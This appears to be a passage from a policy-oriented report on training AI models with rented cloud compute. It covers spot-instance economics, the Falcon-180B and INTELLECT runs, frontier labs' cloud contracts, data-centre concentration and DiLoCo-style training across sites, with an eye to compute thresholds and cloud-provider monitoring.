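Morphing still requires a restart from a checkpoint, and repeated restarts can waste much of a run's time. In *Bamboo* (2022), Thorpe, Zhao and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on 64 single-V100 spot machines from AWS, saving checkpoints continuously in the background. Restarts and lost work took up 77% of the time. Machines tended to disappear in batches. One day's record showed interruptions at 127 separate moments, and at 120 of them all the lost machines were in the same zone (a group of data centres within an AWS region).

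Bamboo gives each machine a spare copy of the next machine's layers. Pipelines always contain some idle time, which each machine uses to run the forward pass for those extra layers. It runs their backward pass only if the next machine disappears, and by then it already has most of what it needs to take over. Neighbouring machines are in different zones, so they seldom disappear together, and this separation usually lowers throughput by less than 5%. With Bamboo, the share of time spent on real progress rose from 23% to 84%. However, it needs about 1.5 times as many machines per pipeline and does not support tensor parallelism.

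### When a discount pays

Thorpe and colleagues paid $0.918 an hour for a spot V100, against $3.06 on demand. A spot GPU therefore has to do at least 30% as much useful work per hour as an on-demand one to be worth renting. To compare them:

cost of one on-demand hour's work = spot price / useful work relative to on-demand

The Bamboo rows below come from the team's GPT-2 results. The checkpointing row assumes that an on-demand run loses almost no time.

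| Set-up | Price per GPU-hour | Useful work per GPU | Cost of one on-demand hour's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $3.06 | 100% | $3.06 |
| Spot, checkpoint and restart | $0.918 | 23% | $3.99 |
| Spot with Bamboo, 10% of machines lost per hour | $0.918 | 69% | $1.32 |
| Spot with Bamboo, 16% lost per hour | $0.918 | 55% | $1.67 |
| Spot with Bamboo, 33% lost per hour | $0.918 | 37% | $2.50 |

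With checkpointing alone, a 70% discount made the work about 30% *more* expensive. Bamboo reduced the cost by more than half at the average interruption rate. At the worst rate it saved only 18%, and the run took more than twice as long as on demand. (The paper gives its own headline saving as a factor of 2.4 in one place and 3.6 in another. The GPT-2 figures work out at 2.3.)

Checkpointing sometimes does better than this. Thorpe and colleagues tested Varuna on BERT, a much smaller model. Their figures imply that at the 10% rate it did about 27% more work per dollar than on-demand machines, although it hung at the 33% rate.

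The discount has hardly changed since. *Spotlight* (2026) puts it at 71.5% across the large providers, which sets the break-even point at 28.5%.

### Distance and data-transfer charges

A customer who can't find enough spot machines in one place may look for them in several regions or clouds. *How Can We Train Deep Learning Models Across Clouds and Continents?* (2023) reports experiments with this approach, training models of 12 million to 560 million parameters on Nvidia's smaller T4 and A10 GPUs. Training slowed as the distances between machines grew, and the researchers had trouble getting spot machines at all. At April 2023 prices, charges for moving data out of a provider's network made up over 90% of the total cost in one case.

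Suppose, for example, that a provider charges two cents a gigabyte, and a GPU in a region of its own exchanges gradients for a 560-million-parameter model once a minute. It sends about 2.2 gigabytes each time, or 134 an hour, which costs $2.70 an hour, nearly three times what Thorpe and colleagues paid for a spot V100. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) describes a less extreme real case, in which placing spot GPUs in different regions could add more than $3,000 a month in network charges to a hardware bill of $2,074. Some smaller providers don't charge for traffic, but their machines tend to be less reliable. The other remedy is to exchange gradients far less often, as in the training method DiLoCo.

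### Spot machines in 2025 and 2026

Getting machines is still a problem, and the easiest ones to rent have the worst network connections. Athlur and colleagues found single-GPU spot machines easier to get than four-GPU ones. *RLBoost* (2025) describes the same pattern with H100s, where small amounts of leftover capacity are generally easier to find. In its tests, the full eight-GPU servers had four network cards with direct memory access, while the two-GPU spot machines had one ordinary card. Account quotas further limit what a customer can rent.

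Cloud providers still give little warning before an interruption, typically 30 to 120 seconds according to *StickyInvoc* (2026). A checkpoint for a 13-billion-parameter model is about 180 gigabytes, which would take 144 seconds to upload over a single 10 Gbps connection. Many machines can each upload a slice, but the connection to storage then becomes the bottleneck. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) proposes fetching the training state from surviving machines wherever possible and downloading only the missing pieces from storage, because links between machines are typically about ten times faster than links to storage.

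Other recent work keeps tightly coupled training off spot machines. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then trains on their scores. Generating answers needs little communication between machines, so spot GPUs can do it even on slow links. *RLBoost* uses spot GPUs for this step and one or two reserved eight-H100 servers for training, with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. *Spotlight* starts from the same division for image-generating models. RLBoost's developers used on-demand machines and replayed a record of real spot interruptions, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show whether a customer could get that many spot H100s.

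### The model sizes reached

| Work | Machines | Largest model | What was done with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlur and colleagues | spot V100s, 10 Gbps | 2.5 billion | trained to the end |
| Athlur and colleagues | 102 spot V100s | 200 billion | speed measurement only |
| Thorpe and colleagues | spot V100s | GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion | trained to a modest target |
| *How Can We Train Deep Learning Models Across Clouds and Continents?* | T4s and A10s, several regions and clouds | 560 million | speed and cost measurements |
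| Zhang and colleagues | 512 A100s on a fast fabric, not spot | 100 billion | proprietary training run |
| *RLBoost* | reserved H100s plus simulated spot H100s | 32 billion | reinforcement learning on an existing model |

Pipeline training over the open internet has since progressed. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes two examples. One is an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Pluralis Research, which reduces the data passed between stages by a factor of up to 100. The other is a 7.5-billion-parameter model that was trained through a network of volunteers.

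Varuna ran a 200-billion-parameter model on such machines, but this does not show that anyone could finish training one there. At about 2,300 tokens a second, the 102 GPUs would have needed nearly 14 years to process a trillion tokens. The 2.5-billion-parameter model that Athlur and colleagues did finish was trained on about 157 billion tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly one four-thousandth of the EU threshold.

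## Falcon-180B and the frontier laboratories: renting a whole cluster

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon-180B on rented AWS hardware and released it in 2023. The language model has 180 billion parameters, and training it took about 1,600 times as much compute as the largest model that Athlur and colleagues trained to completion on spot machines. The institute rented up to 4,096 GPUs that shared one fast network, rather than scattered spare machines.

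### Falcon-180B on Amazon's cloud

The cluster consisted of Nvidia A100s in servers of eight. The model was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports 43,500 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day). That is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the EU threshold, and the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives the same result. If each A100 sustained 125 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, the full cluster would have needed about 85 days. The team planned to enlarge the cluster during training, so the real run probably took longer.

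Each GPU had only 50 Gbps of bandwidth to other servers, a quarter of what the best A100 clusters offered and an eighth of what a GPU in an AWS P5 server gets. To work within this limit, the team divided the model much as Meta later did with Llama 3.1. They used tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs of each server, a pipeline of eight stages, and 64 copies of the whole model. By the arithmetic used for Llama, each GPU sent about 11 gigabytes of gradient data per batch, which takes 1.8 seconds at 50 Gbps, compared with roughly nine seconds of calculation. Almazrouei and colleagues found that bandwidth had little effect on overall speed, even for their largest model. Latency on AWS's network was a bigger problem for the pipeline, especially with smaller models.

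The team also used software to save bandwidth and memory. After each pipeline stage, all eight GPUs in a server hold the same results, so each GPU sent only an eighth of them, and the receiving server reassembled the pieces over its fast internal links. To save memory, the team split the optimizer's records across the 64 copies of the model. That cut memory use from 20 bytes per parameter to 4 + 16/64 = 4.25, so one copy's parameters, gradients and share of the records took up 765 gigabytes instead of 3,600. The team could then use A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory, which were cheaper and easier to get than the 80-gigabyte version.

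Almazrouei and colleagues describe their set-up as something between a supercomputer and a flexible cloud. All the GPUs had to be under the same spine (the top layer of switches in a data-centre network), rather than spread across a region, because jobs that crossed several spines were unreliable.

In other respects the team got the same service as any cloud customer. They read their training text straight from S3, Amazon's general storage service. AWS didn't tell them where their servers sat in the network, so they measured the bandwidth between every pair. Testing 256 pairs at a time can cover all 130,816 pairs among 512 servers in 511 rounds. Their software then assigned the parts of the job that communicate most to the best-connected servers. Whenever the run restarted, AWS supplied a new, anonymous selection of machines, so the team couldn't keep a list of the ones that had caused trouble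 before. Most hardware failures came from A100s with corrupted memory. The corruption did not always produce an error code, so the team ran large test calculations at every start to catch the faulty A100s.

In its developers' tests, Falcon-180B reached 99.5% of the average score of Google's PaLM-2 Large, then one of the strongest language models. A cloud customer could therefore train a near-frontier model on rented machines in 2023. A customer who wanted 512 servers from AWS today would have to negotiate, because self-service reservations are limited to 256.

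### INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster

Prime Intellect, a company best known for training models on machines scattered across the world, used a single cluster for INTELLECT-3. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and spent two months on post-training, which consisted of further training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning.

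The cluster had 512 Nvidia H200s in 64 servers, connected by a 400 Gbps InfiniBand network, a type common in supercomputers. AWS lets a customer reserve up to 64 servers in one block, so a run of this size doesn't require a negotiated contract, whoever owned the hardware in this case.

The team relied heavily on the fast network. They tested its speed before every run, and when it was too slow, an automated search kept dividing the cluster in half until it found the servers with faulty parts. Their optimizer, Muon, needs the whole gradient of a layer's weight matrix in one place, and their first method of collecting the pieces congested the network by starting too many transfers at once. They replaced it with a single coordinated exchange.

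During reinforcement learning, only 16 servers trained the model, while 44 generated answers. Each step took about 25 minutes. The team sent updated parameters to the generating servers while they were still producing answers; otherwise, a step would have taken more than twice as long.

The whole project used at most about 750,000 GPU-hours. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per GPU, that would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but the real figure was certainly much lower, because the two months included trial runs and most of the GPUs were generating text in the later stage. The first round of training on examples covered about 217 billion tokens and took 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. In the team's own tests, INTELLECT-3 nevertheless beat Z.ai's finished version of the same base model on all six benchmarks. An observer who counted only the compute on this cluster would miss the compute Z.ai had used to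 train the base model.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rent

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.19 million, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 1.72 million for Anthropic. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years. Only part of this capacity goes to training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training.

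One likely reason the laboratories rent is that they are young companies that might fail. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* points out that electricity companies hesitate to build lines and power stations for such customers. The laboratories have therefore relied on larger partners to build for them.

Anthropic's contracts are the best known, because the company filed a prospectus for a share sale on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has filed only confidentially. In the amended version of its prospectus, Anthropic commits to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, as Sean reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). It owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. The Amazon contract runs until April 2036, and Anthropic can cancel it only if Amazon materially breaches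 it, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds that Anthropic leases TPUs for five years at a time and buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

The investment firm inter.capital reports that some of these deals cover up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPUs from 2027 to 2031. It also describes a more flexible contract with SpaceX, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for access to the Colossus data centres and either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

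Estimates of Anthropic's total compute commitments differ because they count different things, and Anthropic blacked out its own aggregate figure. One estimate appears in the title of Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it fixed, and a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion that includes potential spending. Very few companies could take on long-term obligations this large. Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that Anthropic's own customers can leave whenever they like.

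The table lists the five largest AI data centres by computing capacity, using Epoch AI's estimates from November 2026. The users' names come from Epoch AI's separate list of sites.

| Site | Owner | Users | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
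| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. Its ranking of 6 November still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts.

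Abilene and New Carlisle each have a single listed user, as do two more Amazon sites, in Madison and Ridgeland, which Epoch AI lists for Anthropic alone. A laboratory that rents such a site is formally a cloud customer, but it gets the kind of large, purpose-built facility that much AI policy assumes frontier training needs. Renting at this scale changes who owns the building but does not hide it.

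### What a run of a given size requires

An H100 that sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Dividing a run's compute by that number gives its GPU-hours, and dividing the GPU-hours by 2,160, the hours in 90 days, gives the number of chips needed to finish in that time.

Large buyers negotiate prices privately, but their total spending allows a rough estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If the 1.19 million H100-equivalents it had at the start of the year ran continuously, that comes to $1.73 per H100-equivalent hour. The true figure is probably lower, since capacity grew during those months. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, or between $1.80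 and $2.10 per H100-equivalent hour, depending on how quickly capacity grew over the year.

The table therefore uses $2 an hour, which is a bulk average across several kinds of chip rather than a list price for an H100. A smaller customer would probably pay more. The SpaceX contract may also be more expensive. If Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month bought only the 280,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, it would be paying about $6 an hour for each, but less if the contract also covered part of Colossus 2. Each extra dollar on the hourly price adds about $7 million to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run.

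The last column applies AWS's purchase limits.

| Training compute | GPU-hours | H100s for 90 days | Cost at $2 an hour | How a customer could buy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | 32 | $140,000 | on demand, if AWS raises the account's quota |
| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | 320 | $1.4 million | by reservation, in one block |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 3,200 | $14 million | by negotiation, or by reservation if the run takes 141 days |
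| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 32,000 | $140 million | only by negotiation |
| 10^27 FLOP | 690 million | 320,000 | $1.4 billion | only by negotiation |

The third row is the EU threshold and the fourth is California's. A run at the EU threshold costs $14 million, which many companies could afford even if they could never sign a contract like Anthropic's. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), was the largest run known to Epoch AI in 2025, and its figures imply about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take 90 days on 160,000 H100s.

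The table covers only the final training run and assumes that it never stops or fails. Developers also pay for experiments and abandoned attempts, and Epoch AI estimates that these used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company that trains a 10^26 FLOP model is therefore likely to rent much more compute than the table shows.

Newer chips reduce the numbers in the third column. Epoch AI's assumptions for Nvidia's GB200 imply about 1.6 quadrillion useful operations a second per GPU in a less precise number format, four times the H100 figure used here. About 8,000 of them could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

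### Who can fill the largest orders

Very few companies can sell the capacity for a 10^27 FLOP run at a single site. In Epoch AI's list, six sites had the equivalent of at least 320,000 H100s at the end of May 2026. Meta owned one, for its own use, and Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI owned the other five. Google's largest listed site was just under that size, but Google has many others.

Each of these sellers necessarily knows about an order this large, because the customer commits to it a year or more in advance, the seller often has to construct buildings for it, and the payments are large enough to matter to both companies' investors. A government that wants to know who could train a model with 10^27 FLOP on rented hardware could learn most of the answer from a handful of firms. The public already knows much of it, though mainly because Anthropic and SpaceX wanted to sell shares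 and had to disclose their major contracts.

This concentration is much weaker for a 10^26 FLOP run, one row up the table. More than 30 sites on the same list had room for the 32,000 H100s such a run needs. They included sites of specialist providers such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, and DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, for which Epoch AI names no user.

Such a run also needs less power than its cost might suggest. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, so 32,000 H100s draw about 41 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI generally maps a site only if it will reach about 100 megawatts, and it warns that smaller sites are harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites then on its map held 44% of the world's AI compute. The map now has 99 sites but still omits a large part of the world's capacity.

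There is little reason to expect concentration at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and the 3,200 chips in the third row are 0.02% of that. The five leading laboratories (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million, or 39%, and Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably goes elsewhere. A regulator who watched only those laboratories and their suppliers would miss most of the hardware that could support a training run at the European threshold.

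Even where there are few sellers, a provider that knows about an order may not know about a training run. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool for research, training and customers. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy only about 4% of New Carlisle. Anthropic also buys from at least four large providers, so none of them sees its full capacity. (The section on cloud monitoring covers how much a provider can tell about the work on its machines.)

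Some cloud providers rent capacity from others or have a stake in their customers. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of sites belonging to two other providers, CoreWeave and Nscale. If Microsoft rents out that capacity, the owner of the chips may not know who is using them. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, according to Mint. That gives Amazon a reason not to make trouble for its customer. Forlini reports that Anthropic now plans its own data centres, where there would be no outside cloud provider to ask.

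The compute needed for a given capability also falls as training methods improve. Each tenfold reduction moves a model up one row in the table, from a contract with one of a few very large providers to an order that dozens of sites could fill, and then to something close to a self-service reservation. Developers can already take a shortcut by starting from a base model that another company has released, which is why INTELLECT-3's developers needed only 64 servers.

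## INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B: pretraining across separate sites

Falcon-180B's developers needed all their servers under one layer of switches. A customer who can't get that many machines in one place could rent smaller groups at several sites and connect them over the internet, but ordinary training would then be far too slow to be practical. Epoch AI estimates the delay for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at 60 Mbps, a typical home upload speed. With 32 bits per parameter, one exchange of gradients would take about eight days. Training needs roughly 235,000 exchanges, one per batch, which would take about 5,000 years in total. Even at 10 Gbps, the exchanges would take more than 30 years.

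Developers have pretrained models with 10 billion and 72 billion parameters on servers at separate sites, connected over the internet. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The servers exchanged data far less often than usual and compressed what they sent.

### How DiLoCo works

Most of this work builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe it as a repeating cycle:

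1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of ordinary steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with. The differences show how far local training has moved each parameter.
4. The sites average their differences, usually with an all-reduce.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. All sites switch to the new version, and the cycle starts again.

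With M sites, each holding one copy (or replica) of the model, the last three steps are:

average difference = (1/M) × sum over sites of (shared parameters − site's parameters)

new shared parameters = outer update(shared parameters, average difference)

If the outer optimizer only subtracted the average difference, the new model would be the average of all the sites' models. DiLoCo normally adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the current one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

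If the sites train alone for 100 steps at a time, they exchange data a hundredth as often as in ordinary data parallelism. Their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training.

### Sending less in each exchange

DiLoCo alone makes the sites communicate less often, but each exchange still covers the whole model, which is 40 gigabytes for 10 billion parameters at 32 bits each.

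Quantization reduces the number of bits per value. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a reduction from 32 bits to eight. The software divides the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal intervals and, for each value, sends only the number of its interval. The receiver replaces that number with the average of the values in the interval. Sites add the results at full precision, because rounding every partial sum would let errors build up.

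Sparsification leaves out most of the values. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo, a DiLoCo variant that divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. That makes 64 × 14 = 896 bits per block instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

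Throwing away the other 4,032 changes would lose a lot of information, so each site keeps a record of what it has not yet sent. This is called error feedback:

to send = this round's changes + 0.95 × leftover from earlier rounds

sent = the 64 largest entries in each block, rounded to two bits

new leftover = to send − sent

A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction grows in the record until it is large enough to go out.

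With sparse updates, unlike in a ring all-reduce, each site has to download more as more sites join. Each site chooses different positions, so every site downloads every other site's update. For 20 sites and 72.7 billion parameters, each site uploads about 2 gigabytes per round and downloads about 38. That download is still about 15 times smaller than in a ring all-reduce of the full 32-bit values.

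Another variant, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different steps instead of all at once, which lowers the peak bandwidth the link needs. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later, with little effect on quality if the delay is short. Epoch AI estimates that streaming, infrequent exchanges and four-bit values together reduce the required bandwidth about 100-fold.

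### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of the EU threshold. It started with four servers of eight H100s each and grew to 14 servers, in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. The links between them ranged from 500 Mbps to 4 Gbps.

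The servers trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, then exchanged eight-bit values. Jaghouar and colleagues measured how the exchange slowed down with distance:

| Location of servers | Median exchange time | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 min | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 min | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 7.8 min | 83.0% |

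Elsewhere they put the worldwide exchange at about seven or ten minutes, and Epoch AI uses the seven-minute figure. Without DiLoCo and quantization, the servers would have had to send four times as much data per exchange, and do so a hundred times as often. At the speed of the worldwide exchange, each 23-second step would have needed a 31-minute transfer.

The internet links were unreliable as well as slow. A fast connection could become slow for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring the links and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the others dropped any server that was silent for six seconds. New servers needed 30 to 60 minutes to download the current model from another participant. The team paused the run during these downloads because servers that joined without a pause caused small jumps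 in the error. When four of 12 servers disappeared at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a checkpoint.

INTELLECT-1 outscored LLaMA-7B, a smaller Meta model trained on the same number of tokens, on five of eight benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 37.5%, well below LLaMA-13B's 46.9%. The models were trained on different text, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of DiLoCo. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which used similar compute and came out around the same time. For its next model, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect used scattered machines for reinforcement learning, which tolerates delays better than pretraining.

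### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens and published the results in March 2026. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Lidin and colleagues described it at the time as the largest collaborative training run across the internet, in both compute and model size.

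Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B training run. Each participant, or peer, needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, and a system on the Bittensor blockchain rewarded useful work. At least 70 peers contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the software used updates from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20.

To check work from strangers, a validator program tests whether a peer's update reduces the model's error on small samples of text. If the update helps more on random text than on the text assigned to that peer, the peer may have copied someone else's work, and the validator gives it a negative score. The software also rescales the updates so that no single peer can dominate the average.

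Although the run was open to anonymous participants, it relied on a commercial cloud service for every exchange between them. Peers uploaded their updates to R2, Cloudflare's storage service, and downloaded one another's updates from there instead of connecting directly.

In each round, the peers had 20 minutes for 30 training steps, followed by an exchange that took 70 seconds on average. By this measure they spent 94.5% of their time computing, though not necessarily at the chips' full speed. The batch size implies about 540 trillion useful operations a second per B200, only about a third more than Meta got from each H100, a chip of the previous generation.

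The 70 seconds are also hard to reconcile with the stated link speeds. Lidin and colleagues assume that no peer exceeds 110 Mbps for uploads or 500 Mbps for downloads. At those speeds, 2 gigabytes would take more than two minutes to upload and 38 gigabytes about ten minutes to download, and the peers would spend only about 60% of their time computing. The timing fits much better if the limits apply to each of a peer's eight GPUs. A peer would then need about 4 Gbps for downloads, which is easy to get in a data centre but not in most homes.

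On standard tests, the model was competitive with two models of similar size that their developers trained in single clusters:

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
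| OpenBookQA | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |

Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from a short final phase of training on higher-quality text, more than a quarter of which was instruction data. Before that phase it scored 62.5%, below both models it was compared with. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so the comparison shows that training over the internet can produce a sound model of this size, but one far behind the frontier of 2026.

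### Who supplied the machines

Thirty sponsors donated computing time for INTELLECT-1, including companies such as Hugging Face, Arcee AI and Hyperbolic, and individuals known only by their online names. Jaghouar and colleagues do not say which sponsors owned their servers and which rented them. Lidin and colleagues do not identify Covenant-72B's peers or say where their B200s came from. Few individuals own a server with eight B200s, so some peers may well have rented theirs. Neither run proves that rented machines can be used for this kind of training, though the method does not depend on who owns the machines.

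A customer with money would have had little reason to spread either run across several sites. At the $2 an hour used earlier for an H100, INTELLECT-1's compute would cost about $83,000 and Covenant-72B's about $670,000. The larger run would need about 155 H100s for 90 days, or 20 servers, which fits easily within one AWS reservation. Using several sites is more useful to a customer who wants more hardware than one provider will rent without negotiation, and this also makes the practice relevant to monitoring by cloud providers.

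Data-transfer charges would not be much of an obstacle. At two cents a gigabyte, each exchange would have cost about 37 cents per INTELLECT-1 server, while renting the server's eight H100s for the same 46 minutes would have cost about $12.

### The cost of more sites and larger models

Charles and colleagues measured how DiLoCo's quality changes with the number of replicas. The table shows how much DiLoCo's loss (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) differed from that of ordinary data parallelism when the replicas exchanged data every 30 steps.

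| Model size | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

(For four replicas at 4 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues print +0.18%, but their loss values give +0.27%.)

Even a 1% difference matters, because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Charles and colleagues fit this formula to their results, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas:

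loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

To cancel out the effect of M replicas, the model has to be M^0.118 times larger. The experiments used 20 tokens per parameter, so a larger model also needs proportionally more text, and total compute rises by the square of that factor, M^0.236. Eight replicas need about 1.6 times the compute of one. Epoch AI estimates a 1.5-fold penalty from the same experiments and extrapolates to a sixfold penalty for 10,000 replicas, while the formula gives nearly ninefold. For 20 replicas, the number in a full Covenant-72B round, the formula gives about twofold, although SparseLoCo may behave differently from plain DiLoCo.

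The true penalty for large models could be smaller, because the formula assumes the same percentage loss at every size. With eight replicas, the measured gap shrank steadily as the models grew, but with four it stayed at about 0.3% from 2.4 billion to 10 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the four-replica results, which predicts that DiLoCo should beat ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but it didn't. They had predicted the training settings for the two largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them, which may explain part of the gap. These results provide little evidence about training across dozens of sites with hundreds of billions of parameters.

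Memory sets a different limit, because in DiLoCo every site holds a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B needs about 1,160 gigabytes, nearly twice the memory of eight H100s. This helps explain why peers needed B200s. The peers also saved space by keeping the record of unsent changes off the GPUs during training. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 10.7 terabytes, so a customer would have to rent a small cluster at every site, with 17 eight-H100 servers on a fast network. Splitting the model into a pipeline across sites avoids this, but the sites then have to exchange data throughout every training step.

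Larger models also need faster links. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth between sites needed to keep them computing 95% of the time:

| Model | Exchange at every step | Every 100 steps | Every 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 222 Gbps | 23 Gbps | 9 Gbps |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 324 Gbps | 34 Gbps | 13 Gbps |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 687 Gbps | 72 Gbps | 28 Gbps |

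These figures are for plain DiLoCo, and stronger compression would reduce them. If the sites spent only half their time computing, 2 Gbps would be enough for Llama 3.1 405B with an exchange every 100 steps.

Epoch AI estimates that four-bit values and sparsification could have supported a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, trained with 64 times the compute. Streaming might allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these methods would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU threshold. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to be the main obstacle soon. That conclusion depends on combining methods that nobody has tested together at that scale, and each of them somewhat reduces quality.

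### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, sites still wait for one another at each exchange, so one slow or broken site holds up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and sends fragments of its model to the syncer, a separate program that runs on ordinary processors. The syncer can combine updates from only some of the learners, giving more weight to those that have processed more text. It then sends the updated fragment back. A learner that fails gets the latest version of the model when it returns.

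Douillard and colleagues found that the syncer should wait briefly for more learners after the first one reports. In a test on two generations of Google's TPUs, waiting for all eight learners gave an average score of 37.6 on image tasks but left chips idle 16% of the time. Proceeding as soon as any one learner reported eliminated the idle time but lowered the score to 25.7. Adding a short wait while the learners were still busy raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any of them idle.

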